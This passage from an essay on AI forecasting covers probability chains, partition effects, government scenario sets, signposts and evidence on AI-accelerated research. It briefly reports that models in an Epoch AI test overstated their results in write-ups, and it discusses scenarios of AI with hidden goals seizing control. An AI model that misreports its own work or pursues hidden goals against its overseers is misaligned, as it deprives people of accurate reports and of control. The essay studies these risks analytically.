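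Multiplying the steps' probabilities is most useful for checking a guess. For the whole sequence to have a 10 percent chance, each of the ten steps needs a probability of about 79 percent. For a 45 percent chance, each needs about 92 percent. Anyone who believed the chance was 45 percent would have to explain which of the table's estimates were far too low, or which steps were unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result was much lower than their intuition. They trusted the calculation, but the gap could equally mean that something was wrong with the steps.

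Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but opinion has moved away from it. By April 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was 2032. Growiec and Prettner report that some prominent researchers now say AGI already exists, while its transformative effects on the economy have yet to come. That fits the 2023 estimate, in which most of the steps concern cost, industry and politics. Setting both software steps to 100 percent raises the combined probability only to 1.7 percent. Setting the cost step to 100 percent as well raises it to 10.4 percent, so a defender of the forecast would have most reason to watch the price of running AI.

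If transformative AGI exists by the deadline, a forecast of 0.4 percent will score 1.98 under IARPA's rule, where the worst score is 2, and a forecast of 45 percent will score 0.6. If it doesn't exist by then, the 0.4 percent forecast will score almost exactly 0 and the 45 percent forecast about 0.4.

### How the list changes the answer

Probability judgements tend to change with how the possibilities are divided up, an effect called partition dependence. Suppose someone lists 22 futures for 2043, and transformative AGI arrives in two of them. A reader with no other information might treat the futures as equally likely and conclude that transformative AGI has a 2 in 22 chance, or 9 percent. If the list instead had 20 futures with transformative AGI, divided by country and type of owner, and only two without it, the same reasoning would give 91 percent.

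The definition used by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders makes the first list easy to write. They point out that neither vehicles that automate every driving job nor robots that run warehouses almost without people would count as transformative AGI. Each could become a separate future in which AI falls short. Their ten steps also make the list easy to extend, because if each step can succeed or fail, there are 1,024 combinations and only one counts as success. Dividing the probability equally among them would give success a 0.1 percent chance without any evidence about AI.

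A tree adds a further difficulty because its probability can be split equally in two ways, neither of which uses any information about the world. In Borretti's tree, an equal split among the ten end points gives Classic Doom and Misuse Doom 10 percent each. An equal split at every fork gives Classic Doom about 4 percent and Misuse Doom 33 percent, because Misuse Doom is reached at the first fork.

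### Pruned trees

Few people would divide probabilities equally on purpose, but experiments show that the layout of a list influences their estimates. The best known used fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. In a 1978 study that Slovic and colleagues summarise, three groups of students considered why a car might not start. One group of 93 saw six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. All the students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category, and the instructions warned that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

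If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Group | People | Causes removed | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

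Most of the missing share went to the causes that were still on the page. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent in the first group of students. In another study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better than the students but still gave "other" less than half the share it should have had.

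The experiment shows that people's answers depended on how the tree was drawn, even among those who knew the subject well. It doesn't show that the full tree gave accurate answers, because the shares treated as correct in the table come from what people said about the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The groups were also small.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 study) also reports that people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Simply adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

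Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. The main problem was availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind. Ambiguity about where a cause belongs can make this worse. Singularity maps have both problems. A reader who has never heard of uploading will not leave room for it under "other", and a coup carried out with AI could belong under either misuse or concentration of power.

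### Unpacking and scenario exercises

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

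P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. "Unpacking" a hypothesis, by naming the separate ways it could come true, usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has 8, which gives 20 percent. If misuse, loss of control and a seizure of power have supports of 1, 1.5 and 1 when people consider them separately, the total is 3.5 and the probability rises to 30 percent. If someone then unpacks "no catastrophe" too, and its support rises to 12, the probability falls back to 23 percent. Nobody has learned anything new about AI at any point.

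The experiments Tversky and Koehler reported confirmed the main predictions. The judged probabilities of two complementary possibilities added up to one, but with more possibilities the parts added up to more than the whole. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many out of 100 such worlds would end a certain way. This only partly helps, since the car experiment asked about every 100 failures and people still neglected the missing causes.

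Tetlock found the same pattern among political experts. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, Tetlock had experts work through scenarios in the hope of making them more open-minded. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, as it also does in experiments on a single outcome. When experts went through several alternatives, their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent, and more detail made the problem worse.

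The effect was stronger in experts than in less specialised professionals, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. It was also stronger in "foxes", Tetlock's term for flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, than in "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. There was limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. A long list of dramatic futures may therefore most mislead the open-minded specialists a mapmaker would most like to consult.

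### Making the numbers safer to use

A mapmaker can reduce these distortions by asking for the same probability under several partitions. One group might estimate the chance of an AI takeover as a single event, while another estimates sudden and gradual takeovers separately. If the first group gives 20 percent and the second gives a total of 35 percent, the map should show both figures, because the gap comes from the wording. Dividing the opposite outcome, no takeover, in equal detail is just as important.

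If scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Suppose experts give five such scenarios 40, 30, 30, 25 and 25 percent, for a total of 150. Dividing each figure by 1.5 corrects the total but may not correct the error that caused it. For example, a scenario that gained support because it was listed twice would still have too large a share. It is better to show the experts the total and ask which estimates they want to lower. The total may also be too high because the scenarios overlap, in which case the map needs correcting rather than the estimates.

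Some probability should go to outcomes nobody has listed. Setting aside 10 percent in the four-question example lowers the listed paths to doom from 18.4 to 16.6 percent. The unlisted outcomes might all be harmless or all disastrous, so the total probability of doom lies between 16.6 and 26.6 percent. The fault-tree results suggest the reserve should be larger than feels natural, because the students gave "other" about a third of its proper share and the mechanics about half. Those ratios come from judgments about cars, so it would be wrong to apply them directly to AI. But a mapmaker can repeat the experiment by hiding a few branches from some of the experts and seeing how much of those branches' probability they give to "other".

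Ranges show the uncertainty that single figures leave out. Suppose p₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, p₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, p₃ between 0.2 and 0.6, and p₄ between 0.05 and 0.3. Then p(doom) lies between 4 and 45 percent. The extremes would be unlikely if the four inputs were independent, but someone who thinks AI will be very hard to control may choose the high end for several of them at once. Even wide ranges are often too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, the true value fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time.

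A range as wide as 4 to 45 percent can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a loss worth 100. It is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 2 percent, which is true across the whole range. Growiec and Prettner similarly use p(doom) without forecasting it. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. If extra wealth could raise human welfare without limit, the planner might accept the gamble, but would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

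## Checking a set of scenarios against events

Probabilities on the branches of a map soon become outdated unless someone updates them as events unfold. Updating them requires scenarios specific enough for events to count as evidence against them. Three recent sets of scenarios written for governments differ a good deal in how specific they are. None of the three gives probabilities, so readers have to judge for themselves which scenarios now look likely.

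### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used evidence up to October 2025. They reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists in computing and robotics, and revised their drafts after comments from a larger expert group. Their main uncertainties included:

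- whether bigger training runs would keep paying off
- whether training in step-by-step reasoning would help outside mathematics and coding
- whether AI would become able to learn continually
- how much AI would speed up its own development

The four scenarios differ only in how capable AI becomes. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each of nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. Hobbs and colleagues also extended trends in the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

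| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Web navigation, mid-2030 | Problem-solving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour | 3 |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the observed rate, every 7 months for software | 24 days | 14 days | 4 |
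| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month | 5 |

This table uses 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week more than four months. Their description of the third scenario mentions tasks that take a human "roughly a month". Someone who took this to mean a working month of 170 hours would declare the scenario fulfilled when tasks reached less than a third of the length in the table.

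The fourth assumption produces singular growth. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, task length becomes infinite after 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues stop the extrapolation at a task length of one month because they think the measure loses its meaning beyond that. They also call the 10 percent figure fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 percent and in 2034 with 3 percent.

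The experts they interviewed expected something like the second or third scenario, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

### The UK's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is the British government's second set of scenarios for 2030. GO-Science made the first in 2023 with more than 70 experts, using the morphological method described earlier. It chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are very important and very uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. A consistency check cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They did not vote on which were most probable, so a scenario's place in the final five is no evidence that it will happen.

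For the 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios but kept most of the structure. It moved constraints such as computing power and data into the capability uncertainty. It also made labour displacement, previously part of adoption, a separate uncertainty, because the old structure did not properly separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

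| Capability by 2030 | Scenario | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, few job losses, harms mostly contained |
| | Open Frontier | Open models nearly match closed ones, and misuse is widespread |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear |
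| | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many workers, and profits go mainly overseas |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | An arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals |

*Augmented Growth* is the only scenario with entirely new themes. GO-Science added it to balance risks and opportunities better. That is a sensible aim for a planning exercise, but it is unrelated to whether an economic boom with few job losses became more likely after 2023.

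GO-Science admits that the set generally assumes more capable AI will lead to more adoption. No scenario is therefore devoted to the combination of very capable AI and slow adoption, which Kapoor and colleagues consider important. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test policies against them. If a scenario fails to come true because the government acted, that is little evidence for or against its other assumptions.

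### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished its set of scenarios in April 2025. It began with 25 factors, kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

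CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios mainly by whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether one actor or many control advanced AI. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. For every ending, CFG gives yearly figures for the largest training run and for the score on RE-Bench, a test that compares AI with human experts on machine learning research.

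CFG left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought such futures unlikely. If one occurs, its absence from the set will reflect that choice.

The stories are the easiest of the three sets to check because they are told year by year. In *Plateau*, the largest public models are trained with well over 10^27 operations by mid-2026, and progress levels off by late 2026 as data and investment run short.

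### Writing signposts

A signpost is an observable event that makes one branch of a map more likely and another less so. Its value depends on how much its probability differs between branches. Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 20 percent to a stall, 50 percent to steady progress and 30 percent to self-accelerating research, and thinks an event has a 5 percent chance of happening in the first case, 30 in the second and 80 in the third. Multiplying each scenario's probability by the event's chance in that scenario gives 0.01, 0.15 and 0.24, which add up to 0.40. If the event happens, dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities of 2.5, 37.5 and 60 percent.

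The spread of coding agents would be a poor signpost, because it occurs even in the slowest scenarios of all three sets. A good signpost needs a measure, a threshold and a period. The three signposts below compare twelve months of progress on a broad capability index with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Branch | Signpost |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | No developer's new model beats the previous best by more than the margin of error, on tests that still leave room for higher scores |
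| Progress continues | The best scores across all developers rise at 0.75 to 1.5 times the earlier rate |
| AI research speeds itself up | Scores rise at more than 1.5 times the earlier rate at two or more developers, and evaluators with internal access attribute most of the extra speed to AI |

A rate between a stall and 0.75 would point to the OECD's slowdown scenario. The condition about room for higher scores matters because if a model already gets 98 percent of the questions right, even a much more capable successor can score only slightly higher. The third signpost requires two developers because one company might have had an unusually slow period before or an unusually lucky one since.

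### Has progress sped up?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the reference period (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

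METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If 80 percent of the extra 0.9 came from AI, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

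Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

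Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

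In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This need not contradict the October report. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI could account for much of each year's progress while the yearly total stays the same. But the remark included no figure, so it cannot count towards a signpost that depends on a rate.

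Anthropic alone therefore meets the third signpost's conditions, though only barely if the true value is at the lower end of METR's interval. Google DeepMind's steady index does not meet them, and nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of a second company. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers falls within the range for continued progress, and no plausible reading of the figures is consistent with a stall.

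### How much of the work can AI do?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI can replace human researchers, rather than just help them, by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

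This was one task, and a model that fails to invent a major method could still save researchers a lot of time on smaller tasks. The result fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Together, the two findings suggest that AI was speeding up human research in late 2026 but had not taken it over. By CFG's definition, too, automated research had probably not arrived. METR's best estimate was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 3, and it measured growth in test scores, not the speed of the whole research process.

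Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Hobbs and colleagues had relied on an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, 60 to 95 percent of the gains came from scale and only 5 to 40 percent from algorithms.

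If Kaplan is right, a limit on the size of training runs is less likely to stop progress than the OECD's first two scenarios suggest. A software feedback loop also becomes more plausible, because most gains already come from software. But human researchers may have found most of the algorithms behind those gains, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures weaken the case for a stall, but they don't show whether progress will be steady or self-accelerating.

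### Which scenarios now look less likely

The OECD's *Progress stalls* has failed as written. In that scenario, AI levels off soon after 2025, when it can complete software tasks of about four hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, by March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The OECD's figure was also low from the start, because it came from doubling a baseline of 137 minutes, while Hobbs and colleagues give 217 minutes for GPT-5 elsewhere. Doubling 217 minutes gives just over seven hours, which is inside the interval. The task lengths alone therefore leave a little doubt that the scenario has failed, but METR's findings from October remove it.

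*Progress slows* looks unlikely too. Its figure for mid-2030 is 48 hours, two doublings above 12. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, the task length of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months, half the time the OECD assumed. Two doublings would take seven months at that pace and fourteen at the OECD's. Progress would have to slow almost at once for the scenario's figure to be right in mid-2030.

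Events have not matched CFG's *Plateau*, in which developers use far more computing power and get little for it. At Anthropic, at least, training runs were less than a tenth of the size the scenario described, and capabilities kept rising. The shortage of money it described did not appear in early 2026 either. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

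The two slow British scenarios, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, are harder to rule out because both predict rapid progress in 2026 and a slowdown only after 2028. Recent evidence makes them less likely only to the extent that it makes a later slowdown less likely. Kaplan's account does this for slowdowns caused by the size of training runs. In *Open Frontier*, however, the slowdown comes from a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips, and nothing METR or Epoch AI measured bears on the chance of such a conflict.

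The evidence is not yet enough to distinguish the OECD's third scenario from its fourth, or the second British trajectory from *Take-Off*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. The best fit is two straight lines, a steeper one for models trained to reason and a flatter one for the rest, but several curves that bend upwards fit almost as well. A single increase in pace would lead to the OECD's third scenario early, whereas a rate that keeps rising would lead to the fourth.

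Another year of data would help. If the rate at Anthropic were still about twice the old one in late 2027, a single change of pace would be the better explanation, while a rate three or four times the old one would favour a self-reinforcing loop. But the rate may be difficult to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

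None of this evidence distinguishes *Augmented Growth* from *Transformation Economy*, because the two scenarios differ in jobs, profits and cooperation rather than in capability. Telling them apart requires other signposts, such as the share of office tasks that companies let AI finish without a person's approval.

### Revising the map

A mapmaker whose scenario has failed can keep it by changing its date. For example, *Progress stalls* could become a plateau that begins in 2028, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after rapid progress until 2027. The revised scenario is reasonable, but the mapmaker should not assign it all the probability of the old one.

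Suppose someone gave a stall before 2031 a 20 percent chance, spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, or 4 percent for each year. If 2026 passes without a stall, its 4 percent is ruled out, and the chance of a stall in the remaining years becomes 16 out of 96, or 16.7 percent. After three years without a stall, it would be 9.1 percent. Someone who postpones the deadline every year and keeps the figure at 20 percent learns nothing from events.

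Definitions can change as well. GO-Science sets its scales relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 in the 2026 edition still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. If a 2028 edition did the same, systems that would have scored 4 in 2026 could score 1, and there would always be a *Slow Burn* scenario, however much AI had improved. Describing each score by tasks that AI can or cannot do, and keeping those descriptions in later editions, would prevent this. When a test becomes too easy, evaluators can run it and its replacement on the same models for a while to convert the old thresholds to the new scale.

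Changes to the structure are less suspect when they let a map show something it could not show before. Separating adoption from labour displacement, for example, made a place for a world where most people use AI and few lose their jobs. Mapmakers should still judge the old edition against events before replacing it, and add a dated note of what changed and whether the reason was an event, a clearer definition or a new idea. CFG recorded a change of this kind when competitive open models from China led it to rewrite one ending of *Take-off*.

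Even a threshold fixed in advance can leave room for argument. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets one for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

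The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either direction, so the verdict depended on the wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Cotra believed that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 10, Anthropic then said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

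An expectation is a forecast by someone who already believes in a branch, so counting it as a signpost on a map would treat that belief as evidence for itself. A company that wants an early warning still has good reason to act on expectations. The signposts above have a related weakness, because their thresholds were chosen after METR had published its figures. Anthropic would have fallen just below a threshold of 2 for the third branch. The data from 2027 will be the first fair test of these signposts.

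## When one scenario is treated as the only possible outcome

Signposts are useful only to people who think more than one future is possible. A group that is certain one scenario will happen has little reason to look for evidence against it.

### How a scenario becomes a default future

In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), the novelist Karl Schroeder uses the term "default future" for the future that everybody assumes will happen. His example of planning for one is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border before the Second World War. The main German attack in 1940 came further north, through the Ardennes forest. Schroeder sees foresight as a way of designing against surprise, which is why planners usually write scenarios in sets, often of four.

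Schroeder describes how people can elaborate one scenario from a set until it becomes a paradigm, a system of beliefs that support each other, with its own culture, champions and institutions. He thought this had happened to the singularity, which began as a shocking alternative to orthodox views of the future and became an orthodoxy itself. Its believers held that computing power would keep growing, that enough of it would produce superhuman intelligence, and that intelligence drives technological and social change. They answered doubts about any one of these beliefs by relying on the others.

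Schroeder concluded that critics needed a rival paradigm, not just another scenario. He proposed the "Rewilding", in which no amount of intelligence can be the main driver of change, and civilisation advances by making its artificial systems more like natural ones. He admitted that these ideas could be wrong and offered them only as a second perspective for planners. He based his claim that the singularity had become an orthodoxy on his impression of what many people in the foresight community believed, so at most a small group may have treated it as the default future.

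The futurist David Wood distinguishes two kinds of false certainty in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*. *Timescale determinism* is confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date, such as 2045. *Outcome determinism* is confidence about what will follow, whether good or bad. Someone can hold either view without the other, for example by being certain that superintelligence will kill everyone but having no idea when.

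Wood objects to assigning a high probability to a narrow range of years for AGI, though not to rough probabilities such as a 50 percent chance by 2050. Forecasters who derive a date from Moore's law leave out software, which could bring AGI much earlier or later, and wars and economic collapses, which could delay it. He also warns that fixed dates make people fatalistic when they could be influencing how AGI arrives. A narrow range can be reasonable when a well-tested theory supports it, as when astronomers predict eclipses to the second, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

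A scenario can also dominate the thinking of someone who doubts it will happen. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes being captivated by the idea that an intelligence explosion would suddenly produce a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the probability well below 50 percent, but his mind kept drifting back to it, and the alternatives felt much less real. He attributes this partly to his liking for science fiction, the high value he placed on intelligence and a very engaging blog post, none of which is evidence about AI.

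Wulfsohn's preoccupation with the scenario ended when he began research that required him to think about other futures in detail. He also came to think he could contribute more in those futures, which he admits made him want to believe in them. This is one person's recollection, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the same scenario has caused bad decisions elsewhere. Still, a survey of probabilities alone would not have revealed his preoccupation.

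### Likely, worth preparing for, or inevitable?

Wulfsohn went on thinking that the god scenario was a real possibility and that people should prepare for it. That is a different position from thinking it likely, and both are different from thinking it inevitable. People who argue about a scenario often confuse three claims:

- The scenario is likely.
- The scenario is worth preparing for.
- The scenario follows by logic from facts that everyone accepts.

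Showing that a scenario is likely requires evidence that favours it over the alternatives. An unlikely scenario can still be worth preparing for, which is why people who expect no fire buy fire insurance. Preparing for a likely scenario may not be worthwhile if it would do little harm or if nothing could change it. Showing that a scenario follows by logic requires finding a contradiction in every alternative, so a single coherent alternative refutes the claim. Logic alone excludes very little here, since definitions ruled out only six combinations in the 36-cell table and every further cut was a judgement.

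People can easily defend one of these claims with an argument for another. Suppose a sceptic asks why an AI takeover is inevitable and is told that even a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify drastic action. That may be true, but it is a reason to prepare, and anyone who gives it accepts that the takeover might not happen.

### From "AI can improve AI" to a single outcome

The usual argument for inevitability starts from the fact that AI can help build better AI. The table reconstructs one version, which ends in extinction.

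| Step | What the step depends on | Needs an empirical premise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI helps build better AI | Observation of AI companies | Yes |
| 2. Each round of improvement adds at least as much capability as the last | AI's research ability grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research | Yes |
| 3. With enough rounds, capability passes any level | Arithmetic, given step 2 | No |
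| 4. The rounds continue until AI is superintelligent | Chips, energy, experiments and politics allow it, and no technical ceiling comes first | Yes |
| 5. One project gets far ahead of all others | Rivals cannot copy its improvements in time | Yes |
| 6. That project's AI takes control of the world | Superior intelligence is enough to overcome its operators and everyone else | Yes |
| 7. The AI causes human extinction | Its training gave it goals that conflict with human survival | Yes |

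An optimist could change the last premise and end with paradise. In both versions, only step 3 follows by logic alone.

Step 1 now has good support. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The other premises are less certain. If someone treated step 1 as certain and gave each of the five remaining empirical steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole sequence would have a 59 percent chance. It could be the most likely future, but it wouldn't be the only possible one. The total risk of extinction could be higher than 59 percent, because there are other routes to it. For example, several projects might build dangerous AI at about the same time, which would make step 5 unnecessary.

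A defender of a single scenario could drop its details and argue only that a takeoff must happen eventually. If the chance of a takeoff were at least 1 percent every year, the chance over 500 years would be more than 99 percent. But that yearly minimum is another empirical premise. A lasting worldwide ban or a permanent collapse of civilisation could bring the chance close to zero. If a collapse and a takeoff each had a 1 percent chance every year, they would be equally likely to come first. Even if a takeoff were certain, it would still be unclear who would control it and what kind of world would result.

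### How imagining an outcome makes it seem likely

Psychologists have found that imagining an event tends to make people expect it. In an experiment John Carroll reported in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

Imagining doing something can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave some householders information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves using it. About 47 percent of those who imagined using it later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who only received information.

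Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a remedy in three experiments published in 1995. Participants explained why either one or two hypothetical outcomes might happen, then judged probabilities. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias only if that outcome was plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. Someone who has spent months imagining a sudden takeoff should therefore try to explain a plausible gradual one. Explaining why AI might disappear altogether would probably not help.

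These experiments didn't test people who had studied a subject for years, though Wulfsohn's experience fits the results well. The remedy also has limits, since experts in Tetlock's exercises gave several scenarios probabilities totaling far more than 100 percent. Explaining one or two serious alternatives may help more than reading a long list of vivid ones.

### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Its scenario goes from unreliable AI assistants in 2025 to automated coding and then superintelligence in 2027. The race to build stronger AI continues in one of its two endings and slows down in the other.

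*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess and one of many possible futures, and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main questions, such as timing and government involvement. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop. Even if a story had ten such details and each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have less than a 3 percent chance. Readers who take every detail as a forecast therefore believe something that Lifland and his co-authors do not.

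The title caused confusion as well. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, or the *mode*. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over many later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer medians, which exaggerates any delay.

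Their forecasts did move later, and then earlier again:

| Date | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with somewhat later medians | Trends, war games and comments from experts |
| Early 2026 | Median for full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for coding moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete |
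| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Speed-ups reported by engineers, and revenue |
| November 2026 | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the authors expect AI to automate coding before it can replace researchers.

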